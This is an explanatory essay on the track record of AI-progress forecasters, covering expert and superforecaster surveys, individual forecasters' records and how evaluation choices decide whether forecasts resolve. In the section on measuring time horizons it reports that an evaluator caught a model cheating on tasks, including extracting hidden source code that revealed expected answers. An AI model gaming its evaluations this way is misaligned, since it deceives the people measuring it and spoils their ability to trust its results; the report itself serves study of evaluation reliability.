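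AI researchers have also had trouble predicting the results of individual experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed natural language processing researchers pairs of research ideas and asked which had performed better when tested. The researchers were right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Wen and colleagues also trained a language model on past results and gave it a tool for looking up papers. It was right 64.4% of the time on the same task.

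The model beat 50%, so the descriptions contained some usable information about which idea would win, but the researchers' experience hadn't taught them to use it. Picking the winning idea is very different from forecasting a benchmark's best score. Hundreds of experiments contribute to a benchmark record, and their individual surprises partly average out, so a researcher who can't pick the winning idea might still forecast the record well.

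### Differences in belief since 2025

LEAP should eventually provide a much better test than the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and surveys them roughly every month alongside superforecasters and the public. LEAP has many more AI specialists than the XPT had. The experts seem to take the work seriously, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. LEAP's superforecasters mostly qualified through the geopolitical contest of 2011 to 2015, so the comparison with experts is still uneven.

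LEAP has published differences in what professions expect, which don't show who is right, and many of these differences are small. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar estimates of the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The experts disagreed far more among themselves. The middle half of their forecasts for 2040 ranged from 30% to 81%, so knowing that someone is an AI expert would tell you very little about their forecast.

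A survey of economic forecasts published in March 2026 found something similar. It covered academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and members of the public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American economic growth of about 2.5% a year, so the median growth forecast among AI company employees was close to that among economists.

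The older division between experts and superforecasters reappears on some questions about fast progress. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a survey about "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with improvements in how well developers use it. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The ratio is the same as in the XPT's AI results, but that doesn't mean the experts are right again, since the superforecasters will get the better score if the acceleration doesn't happen.

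LEAP has also begun to repeat its questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), panelists again answered the first survey's question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Nobody can score these updates until the question resolves.

Superforecasters, unusually, expected the fastest progress when LEAP asked about their own profession. The question was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. This fits the pattern in the XPT, where specialists in AI and in climate technology both expected more from their own field than outsiders did. Many panelists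 added that beating the benchmark might not mean much, because AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, and badly on geopolitics.

All three medians were later than the date given by a simple trend line. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated the recent improvement in AI forecasts and projected parity with superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Parity comes before a clear win, so the panelists' later dates don't necessarily contradict this. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's scores, says the institute considers the newer results closer to parity than to a clear AI lead, because many of the uncertainty ranges overlap. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, disputes even that. It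 says AI hasn't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

If AI clearly wins at forecasting before 2028, all three groups will have underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters will have come closest, as AI experts did on MATH and MMLU.

So far, professional background has predicted how much change people expect better than it has predicted their accuracy. AI experts expected more progress on AI benchmarks between 2022 and 2025 than superforecasters did, and were closer to the truth. It would be reasonable to give them somewhat more weight than superforecasters on similar questions, but not much more, because there were few of them and they did badly on the Olympiad. Machine-learning experts were too optimistic about whether AI would save programmers time, and economists were almost equally so. Benchmarks measure what a model can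 do on a fixed set of tasks, while METR's trial measured whether AI helped people who already knew their work. Someone who had underestimated benchmark progress and responded by expecting more from AI everywhere would have overestimated the time savings even more.

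## Whether good AI forecasters stay good from year to year

No published study appears to have scored the same people on AI questions in two different years and checked whether the accurate ones stayed accurate. Such studies exist for geopolitical questions, and Karvetski and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.70 between forecasters' accuracy in one season and the next. Sarma and colleagues list tracking accuracy on AI milestones six to 24 months away as a gap in the field. They propose filling it with frequent tournaments that give more weight to people who do well.

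Only partial records exist so far. Some cover one person or team over several years, and the largest covers hundreds of people over a single year.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI models would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which Steinhardt's group had created, and MMLU. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to their accuracy, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

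The best MATH score when the forecasts were made was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had given scores that high almost no probability on either benchmark. Their forecasts were also somewhat too low on a video benchmark, and somewhat too high on a benchmark that measures how well image-recognition systems withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

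The MATH forecast missed by so much only because Google's Minerva model set the 50.3% record on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was around 7%, so if the result had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too optimistic about AI.

Still, forecasters with more time and better tools also missed it. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a well-known track record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who had a good general record, called his own MATH forecast "quite poor". A strong track record did not ensure a good forecast here, but one question is little evidence of either forecaster's overall skill.

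Steinhardt also underestimated progress. He recorded no forecast of his own in 2021, but he wrote he was surprised that the forecasters expected AI to score more than 50% on MATH by 2025. AI reached that score three years early. He thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, but he based this on conversations because nobody had recorded those researchers' forecasts.

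In July 2022, he registered his own probability distributions for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, and the MMLU result at his 66th. Both were near the middle, so he did much better this time. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get two independent results between the 25th and 75th percentiles only a quarter of the time, so he was probably a bit lucky as well as better prepared.

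Steinhardt also had the news about Minerva. So did the Metaculus crowd, whose forecasts on the same date were similar to his and, in his view, slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters had another month and could read his published predictions, but the MMLU result was still far outside their range. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that just combining two existing methods would give 74.2%. Recent news seems to have been necessary for a good forecast in 2022, but some people used it better than others.

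Steinhardt also checked whether his reasons had been right. He had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that companies usually train larger models on more data. He had correctly expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from scaling up. This check is useful because a forecaster can get two numbers right by accident, but is less likely to get the causes right by accident too.

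He ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself about equal at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The XPT hadn't asked about 2023, so he compared its forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus expected a year later. He turned out to be right about the order of the two XPT groups on MATH and MMLU.

The series provides too little evidence for Sarma and colleagues' claim that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. It has no recorded researchers' forecasts from the first year, and most of the second-year experts were people who had joined the XPT. Steinhardt is the only expert whose two years can be compared, and his first-year "forecast" was an expression of surprise. Hypermind's crowd missed MMLU badly in both years, which might be a sign of lasting weakness,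 but its members may have changed in between.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 has far more forecasters, and all of them recorded numerical forecasts. AI Digest recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were not a representative sample of people who follow AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

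The table gives Epoch AI's results for the seven questions with numerical answers, leaving out the four on OpenAI's risk ratings. The last column shows the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the actual outcome. Revenue is the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and public concern is the share of Americans who named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

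| Question | Value shown at the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
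| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The crowd did well on benchmarks. Its median was almost exactly right on two of the five, and it correctly expected large gains on all of them. This is a big improvement on 2022, when Hypermind's forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by six points and they rose by 43. The comparison shows that a crowd in late 2024 was prepared for fast progress, but it can't show that anyone had learned, because the people and benchmarks were different and about two thirds of the later respondents answered after OpenAI had announced o3.

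On most benchmarks, the intervals contained the result about as often as they should have. But only about a third of the people who answered a question gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful ones. The 85.8% share for OSWorld may still refer to the result Epoch AI first gave, 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%.

The revenue forecasts were the least accurate, partly because of an error by AI Digest. It gave respondents a starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August figure for OpenAI, when the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the gap, and the rest came from underestimating growth. Respondents might also have confused annualized revenue (December's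 revenue times twelve) with the total for the year, but only two of the 33 written explanations clearly show this mistake.

People who expected human-level AI soon did no better than people who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, respondents whose median date was 2030 or earlier had an average accuracy score of −0.014, and those with later dates averaged +0.059, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). A gap at least this large would appear 39% of the time if the two groups were equally accurate. People with early dates tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, which helped their accuracy on Cybench and hurt it on SWE-bench Verified, and the effects roughly cancelled over the five benchmarks.

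Individuals' rankings partly reflect when they answered the survey. The AI Futures Project, which helped run it, published where three of its staff placed on the 413-person leaderboard. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3, so only eight of the top 41 came from that group, although it made up a third of the leaderboard. Anyone checking whether the best forecasters of 2025 repeat their success should therefore rank early and late respondents separately.

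### Ajeya Cotra from 2025 to 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. She entered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, and still beat nearly everyone who had that news. She then published further forecasts for 2026 and has graded them twice, so hers is one of the few individual records that cover more than one year.

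Her errors in 2025 were surprisingly large for someone in third place. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and too high on public concern. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion, which was barely more accurate than the survey's median. She could still come third because the leaderboard ranks forecasters against each other.

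She noted that her errors were the opposite of the ones people are usually warned about, which are underestimating benchmarks and overestimating practical usefulness. She felt she had made the usual mistake in earlier years, but she hadn't registered clear predictions then, so nobody can check.

In January 2026, she forecast that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of just under five hours. At the long-run rate of slightly less than two doublings a year, the longest time horizon would reach somewhat under 20 hours. Her forecast was a little higher because recent progress might have been faster. Doubling every four months would bring it to about 38 hours, near the top of her range.

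By early March, she thought the forecast was "much too conservative", because METR had estimated the time horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person longer than eight hours. But the model had solved 14 of those at least some of the time, and AI agents had also built large programs, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. She doubted that METR could create enough long tasks to measure time horizons through the end of the year, so the forecasts of 24 hours and of more than 100 hours may never be properly scored.

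Her January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index looks about right, though her forecast for another measure of AI progress, made the same day, was far too low. She expected the index to rise 15 points over the year, from 154 to 169, and in September it was still rising at about 14 points a year.

In January she also described ten tasks, an easier one and a harder one in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports the tasks' status on 13 August, which she judged with help from two AI models.

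| Field | Task at 80% | Standing | Task at 20% | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of near-festival quality | Not done |
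| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, somewhat ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in logistics and video.

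That is her overall impression, but the count of completed tasks is less clear evidence. If an unfinished task's chance of being completed stayed the same each month, her 80% forecasts would imply about three of the five easier tasks done by mid-August, and her 20% forecasts would imply 0.6 of the harder ones. The actual count was about three easier tasks and either none or one of the harder ones. Progress may well speed up within a year as better models arrive, in which case three easier tasks by mid-August is ahead of her forecasts. But if the year ends with four easier tasks and one harder one done, her probabilities will have been perfectly calibrated.

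She adds the caveats that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI, and that several people she respects told her in January that her forecasts were too bold.

Cotra's forecasts were too high on benchmarks one year and too low on software the next, so her third place didn't come from a permanent habit of expecting fast or slow progress. Her record can't show whether a high rank persists. She graded her 2026 forecasts herself, without ranking them against anyone else's, so she may have been more or less accurate than others who answered the same questions. She also drew attention partly because of her 2025 result, and people picked for an excellent year usually do somewhat worse the next, even if they are skilled.

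### Other forecasts that events overtook, or didn't

Several of the LEAP panelists' short-range forecasts soon looked too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and that the question therefore can't resolve below 33%.

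Results reached the experts' 2030 forecast within weeks, so the experts were clearly too low, but only by about three problems. A reader pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two solved problems and 33% is five. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest time horizon that an AI model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That exceeded the public's median and was within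 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original estimate. They may not have calculated it that way, but their forecast matches the older trend, even though METR had already found a faster one. If the time horizon doubled only every seven months after 8 May, it would still reach about 6.7 hours by the end of the year.

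The superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. In the XPT, the superforecasters had expected less progress than the experts on all the AI questions with known results. The 2025 lesson that superforecasters are too cautious about AI therefore stopped holding within a year, at least for this question.

The AI Futures Project has graded itself on a much more detailed set of predictions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027. For each quantity, the team compared actual progress with the progress predicted in the scenario. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

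The figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, so the team averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. A plain average of the predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Because the team was grading itself, its choice of the less flattering method is somewhat reassuring.

The overall pace also combines errors in opposite directions. *AI 2027* predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the team counted a best score of 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, but its annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, a little above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as the team's model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as its published graph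 showed, because the curve on the graph was drawn incorrectly.

Outsiders have judged AI 2027's forecasts less harshly than the AI Futures Project has. *Checking in on AI-2027* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of September and calls this "remarkably close" to the prediction, while the AI Futures Project calls progress on the same benchmark surprisingly slow. They mostly agree about what happened but differ over how much a miss of three points and one month should count. Some of the gaps have also closed since then. A commenter on Second Thoughts who appears to be one of the graders says that revenue has pulled further ahead of the scenario and valuation is now about on track.

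The team lengthened its timelines during 2025, when progress seemed slower than it had expected. Then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI had improved at coding faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo had thought that AI would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success to replace human programmers, but he cut this to one year after seeing Opus 4.6. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again. These revisions are reasonable reactions to news, but they make it hard to describe the team's forecasts as consistently too early or too late.

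The *State of AI Report*, an annual review that has published predictions since 2018 and graded them a year later, has the longest record. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. There were 5 hits out of 10 in both 2024 and 2025, and 2 out of 10 in 2026. The drop in 2026 could be chance. A team with a constant hit rate of 48% would get two or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time, so one such result in eight years wouldn't be strange.

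This record is long but of limited help, because most of the predictions concern investment, regulation or products rather than AI capabilities, and none has a probability attached. A team could raise its hit rate by making safer predictions. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) also warns readers to treat the team's partial hits with suspicion, since the team grades itself.

### When errors change direction

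AI forecasters mostly underestimated progress up to 2022, but their later errors went in both directions.

| Forecasts | AI moved faster than forecast | AI moved more slowly than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, for June 2022 | MATH, MMLU, video | Resistance to deceptive images |
| Steinhardt, for June 2023 | MMLU, slightly | MATH, slightly |
| AI Digest survey median, for 2025 | Cybench, OSWorld, revenue | SWE-bench Verified, public concern |
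| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | OpenAI's revenue | SWE-bench Verified, valuation |
| Cotra, for 2025 | FrontierMath, revenue | Most other benchmarks, public concern |
| Cotra, for 2026 so far | Time horizon, mathematics | None clearly |

In 2025, forecasters who were about right or too high on SWE-bench Verified were still far too low on revenue. Expecting more from AI would have improved their revenue forecasts but made their benchmark forecasts worse.

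A forecaster with a fixed bias can look skilled when the crowd's errors all go in the opposite direction. For example, an optimist who knows nothing about benchmarks might always add ten points to the crowd's forecast. For June 2022, this would have cut the average error on MATH and MMLU from about 24 points to 14. For 2025, it would have improved on the survey's median forecast for Cybench and OSWorld but done worse on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The average error across those four benchmarks would have been 9.8 points, compared with 10.1 for the median, so the optimist's apparent skill would have vanished with no change in method.

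A pessimist who subtracted ten points from the crowd's forecasts would have been closer than the crowd on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, but would have missed by an average of nearly 17 points across the four benchmarks. If AI progress stalled for a year, the same pessimist would rank first, and people might credit them with recognizing that expectations were too high.

The same problem can make skill seem to last when it doesn't. If AI outran the crowd's forecasts for three years in a row, an optimist would beat the crowd each time, and the correlation between years would look like lasting skill. An expert who forecast higher than the crowd on Cybench and lower on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have shown some understanding that general optimism or pessimism about AI couldn't explain.

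The 2025 survey offers a little evidence of skill beyond a general belief that AI would be a bigger deal. The AI Futures Project says its three named staff did particularly well on Cybench, where AI scored higher than the crowd expected, and on public concern, which grew less than the crowd expected. That belief would have helped on Cybench but hurt on public concern. However, their worst results came from expecting too much progress, on SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and on RE-Bench for Kokotajlo and Larsen. On capabilities alone, their results look fairly similar to those of someone who was simply optimistic about AI progress.

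### Where the 2026 survey stands

The AI Digest survey for 2026 offers the first chance to compare the accuracy of a large group of forecasters from one year to the next. Entries closed on 25 January, and the questions cover benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to the matching question on Manifold, one is about METR's time-horizon doubling time as of 31 December 2026. Outcomes count up to that date, so as of October there are no final scores and no leaderboard to compare with the one for 2025.

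Once the scores are in, the organisers could correlate the results of everyone who entered both years. The people who return may not be typical, since those who did badly in 2025 have less reason to come back. Respondents can also answer any subset of the questions, so some pairs of scores will be based on very few answers. The 2025 ranking depended mostly on whether people forecast before or after o3, so the organisers would need to adjust that year's scores for timing before comparing the two years.

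LEAP may eventually give a better answer. The Forecasting Research Institute has already matched 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth waves, but only to see how their views had changed. It has said it wants to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions such as LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics.

Panelists' written explanations might help identify accurate forecasters before they have long track records. In the geopolitical data, Karvetski and colleagues found that a combined score for the quality of a forecaster's explanation predicted the accuracy of a single forecast slightly better than the forecaster's past accuracy did, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.13. Both correlations are weak, but an explanation is available on the day of the forecast, without the years it takes to build a track record on AI questions.

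## How the way an evaluation is run decides whether a forecast was right

Comparing forecasters from year to year only makes sense if the recorded outcomes are reliable. After forecasts about an AI evaluation are in, people still decide who runs the test, what tools and budget the model gets, which version of the tasks to use, and whether to publish the result. The outcome depends partly on these choices, so any of them can make a good forecast look bad.

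### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate depends on how METR counts attempts that involved cheating. The last column of the table gives the Brier score of a forecaster who gave a 60% probability that the horizon would exceed 24 hours.

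| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range | Score of a 60% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.36 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 0.16 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | 0.16 |

The standard rule may understate Sol's ability, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting exploits as successes overstates it. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have changed the 11.3-hour figure.

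The forecaster's score changes by 0.20 depending on whether the accepted figure is 11.3 or 71 hours. That is large compared with the usual differences between forecasters. On the XPT's Olympiad question, the Brier scores of the experts and superforecasters differed by 0.11. When an event has a 10% chance, someone who correctly says 10% beats someone who says 20% by only 0.01 on average. In a survey of eleven questions, a 0.20 change on one question moves a person's average by 0.018, which is more than that 0.01 advantage.

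The rule for handling cheating can also reverse a ranking. A forecaster who had said 40% would score 0.16 if METR's standard figure counted and 0.36 if the 71-hour figure did, beating the first forecaster in one case and losing in the other. Agreeing on a rule wouldn't fully settle who was right, because 24 hours lies inside both of the ranges that METR gives. The data can't show whether Sol's horizon passed 24 hours, but a yes-or-no question still has to be resolved one way or the other.

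Time horizons are uncertain even without cheating, as the wide range for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

### Tools, attempts and money

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

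A forecast of 80% would have been 17 points too high or 20 points too low, depending on the harness. Both scores are valid, and ARC Prize now reports them both. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own features.

OpenAI had argued for such features two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to keep working out the game from scratch. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also support its argument.

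News coverage then mixed the two set-ups. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the 99.9%, and many outlets compared it with Sol's official score of 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW had made this comparison itself. The difference between the two models is 92 points in the mixed comparison but 55 points on the Standard harness, so anyone who relied on the headlines would have overestimated how fast AI was improving.

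A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each problem. OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, but AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* says this was the best of five attempts and didn't count for the survey, which allowed one. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Epoch AI nevertheless lists 71.7% as the benchmark's score after the o3 announcement, and reports that some respondents started their reasoning from about 72%. That may partly explain why the median forecast for this benchmark was too high.

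A $20,000 spending limit on the Astra question would have excluded every run with the Standard harness, all of which scored lower and cost more than $26,000, but allowed the 99.9% run, which cost about $19,000. In a footnote to her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that the exact budget rarely matters, because an AI usually either fails at any realistic price or succeeds cheaply. Astra's results mostly support her claim about budgets. But the amount of reasoning that ARC Prize allowed did matter under the Standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% on the "low" setting and 62.7% on the highest. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting.

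### When the tasks change

In the AI Digest survey for 2025, respondents forecast scores on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark that its maintainers update continuously. The maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and had changed another 10% of the instructions by the time Epoch AI wrote up the survey. About a tenth of the tasks also use live data from the web, so they can change without anyone editing them. The final score of 72.6% is therefore on a largely different test from the one respondents had read about. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also scored 72.6% on a newer version, OSWorld 2.0, so a reader who overlooked the version number could wrongly conclude that AI made no progress at using computers in 2026.

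The survey's RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but the result of 1.13 came from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. The model's score on all seven would have been 0.95 if it had averaged 0.5 on the other two, and 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. The median forecast of 1.1 was close to the reported result, but nobody knows how close it was to the answer to the original question. An omission made little difference on Cybench, where Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82%, and would have scored 80% or 82.5% with the missing task included.

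Correcting a benchmark can also affect whether a forecast turns out to be right. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50. In January, Cotra had forecast a score of perhaps 80% on the three easier tiers by the end of the year, and she couldn't have known that the answer key would change. If some of the old answers were wrong, a model that solved those problems correctly would have lost marks, so the correction probably raised scores.

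Each problem in the hardest tier is worth 2.3 points, so the 98% that OpenAI reports for Astra is presumably 42 problems out of 43, or 97.7%. A question about whether any model would reach 98% could then resolve either way, depending on whether the score is rounded.

METR has also replaced its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the 60% forecast of a horizon above 24 hours would score 0.16 after all, and the result would be near the top of the range Cotra gave in January. She had expected METR to add new tasks and wrote that she wasn't thinking too hard about how they would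 change the mix.

### Results that nobody publishes

A model can have an ability that never shows up in a published score. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench in 2025, but nobody had tested them on it. Many survey respondents lowered their Cybench forecasts because they expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, as a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Some of the median forecast's error therefore came from misjudging companies' openness rather than AI's hacking ability.

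Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that some model will be able to reach a score this year and, if one can, a 75% chance that someone will run the right test and publish the result in time. They should then put 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% on the question resolving "yes". Another forecaster might also reach 60% by thinking that a capable model is less likely but a timely published test is more likely, and both would get the same Brier score.

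Unreleased models make it harder to check what AI can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only public models, but according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR has seen results for three internal Anthropic models that are better than any the public has used. The best AI system and the best public one can therefore have different scores on the same day.

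Evaluators who get early access may also give up some control over what they publish. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

### Thresholds that companies declare

The AI Digest survey for 2025 also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four areas by the end of the year.

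| Risk | Rating when asked | Median chance of a rise | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | 60% | Rose | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium | 30% | Rose | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low | 65% | Rose | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium | 40% | Category abolished | None |

These starting ratings come from Epoch AI. AI Digest lists cybersecurity as already "Medium" and the chemical and biological category as "Low". This is probably a mix-up, because the cybersecurity question would then have been answered before anyone made a forecast.

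The organisers had expected to rule the chemical and biological question ambiguous after OpenAI rewrote its rating system. They eventually ruled it a "yes", which seems reasonable because Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 also met the old definition by giving non-experts meaningful help. Including the question raised the median forecasts' average score on this part of the survey from 0.14 to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

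The answer to a question like this depends on a company's decision as well as a model's capability. The company may hesitate to report a danger because doing so brings costs and criticism, or it may declare a threshold reached as a precaution, before it is sure. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having the dangerous ability. If the company would declare it 60% of the time when the model has the ability and 10% of the time when it doesn't, the chance of a declaration is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%. Respondents who put the chance of the chemical and biological rating at 30% may have underestimated the models or the company's candour. Their comments suggest they did some of both, though Epoch AI puts more weight on their underestimating the models.

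Small differences in wording can also give similar questions different answers. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report on its November 2026 models, in which OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, but not GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI calls Astra the first model with this rating that it is "deploying externally". An internal model could have received this rating earlier, so a question about when any OpenAI model first receives it might have an earlier answer than a question about released models.

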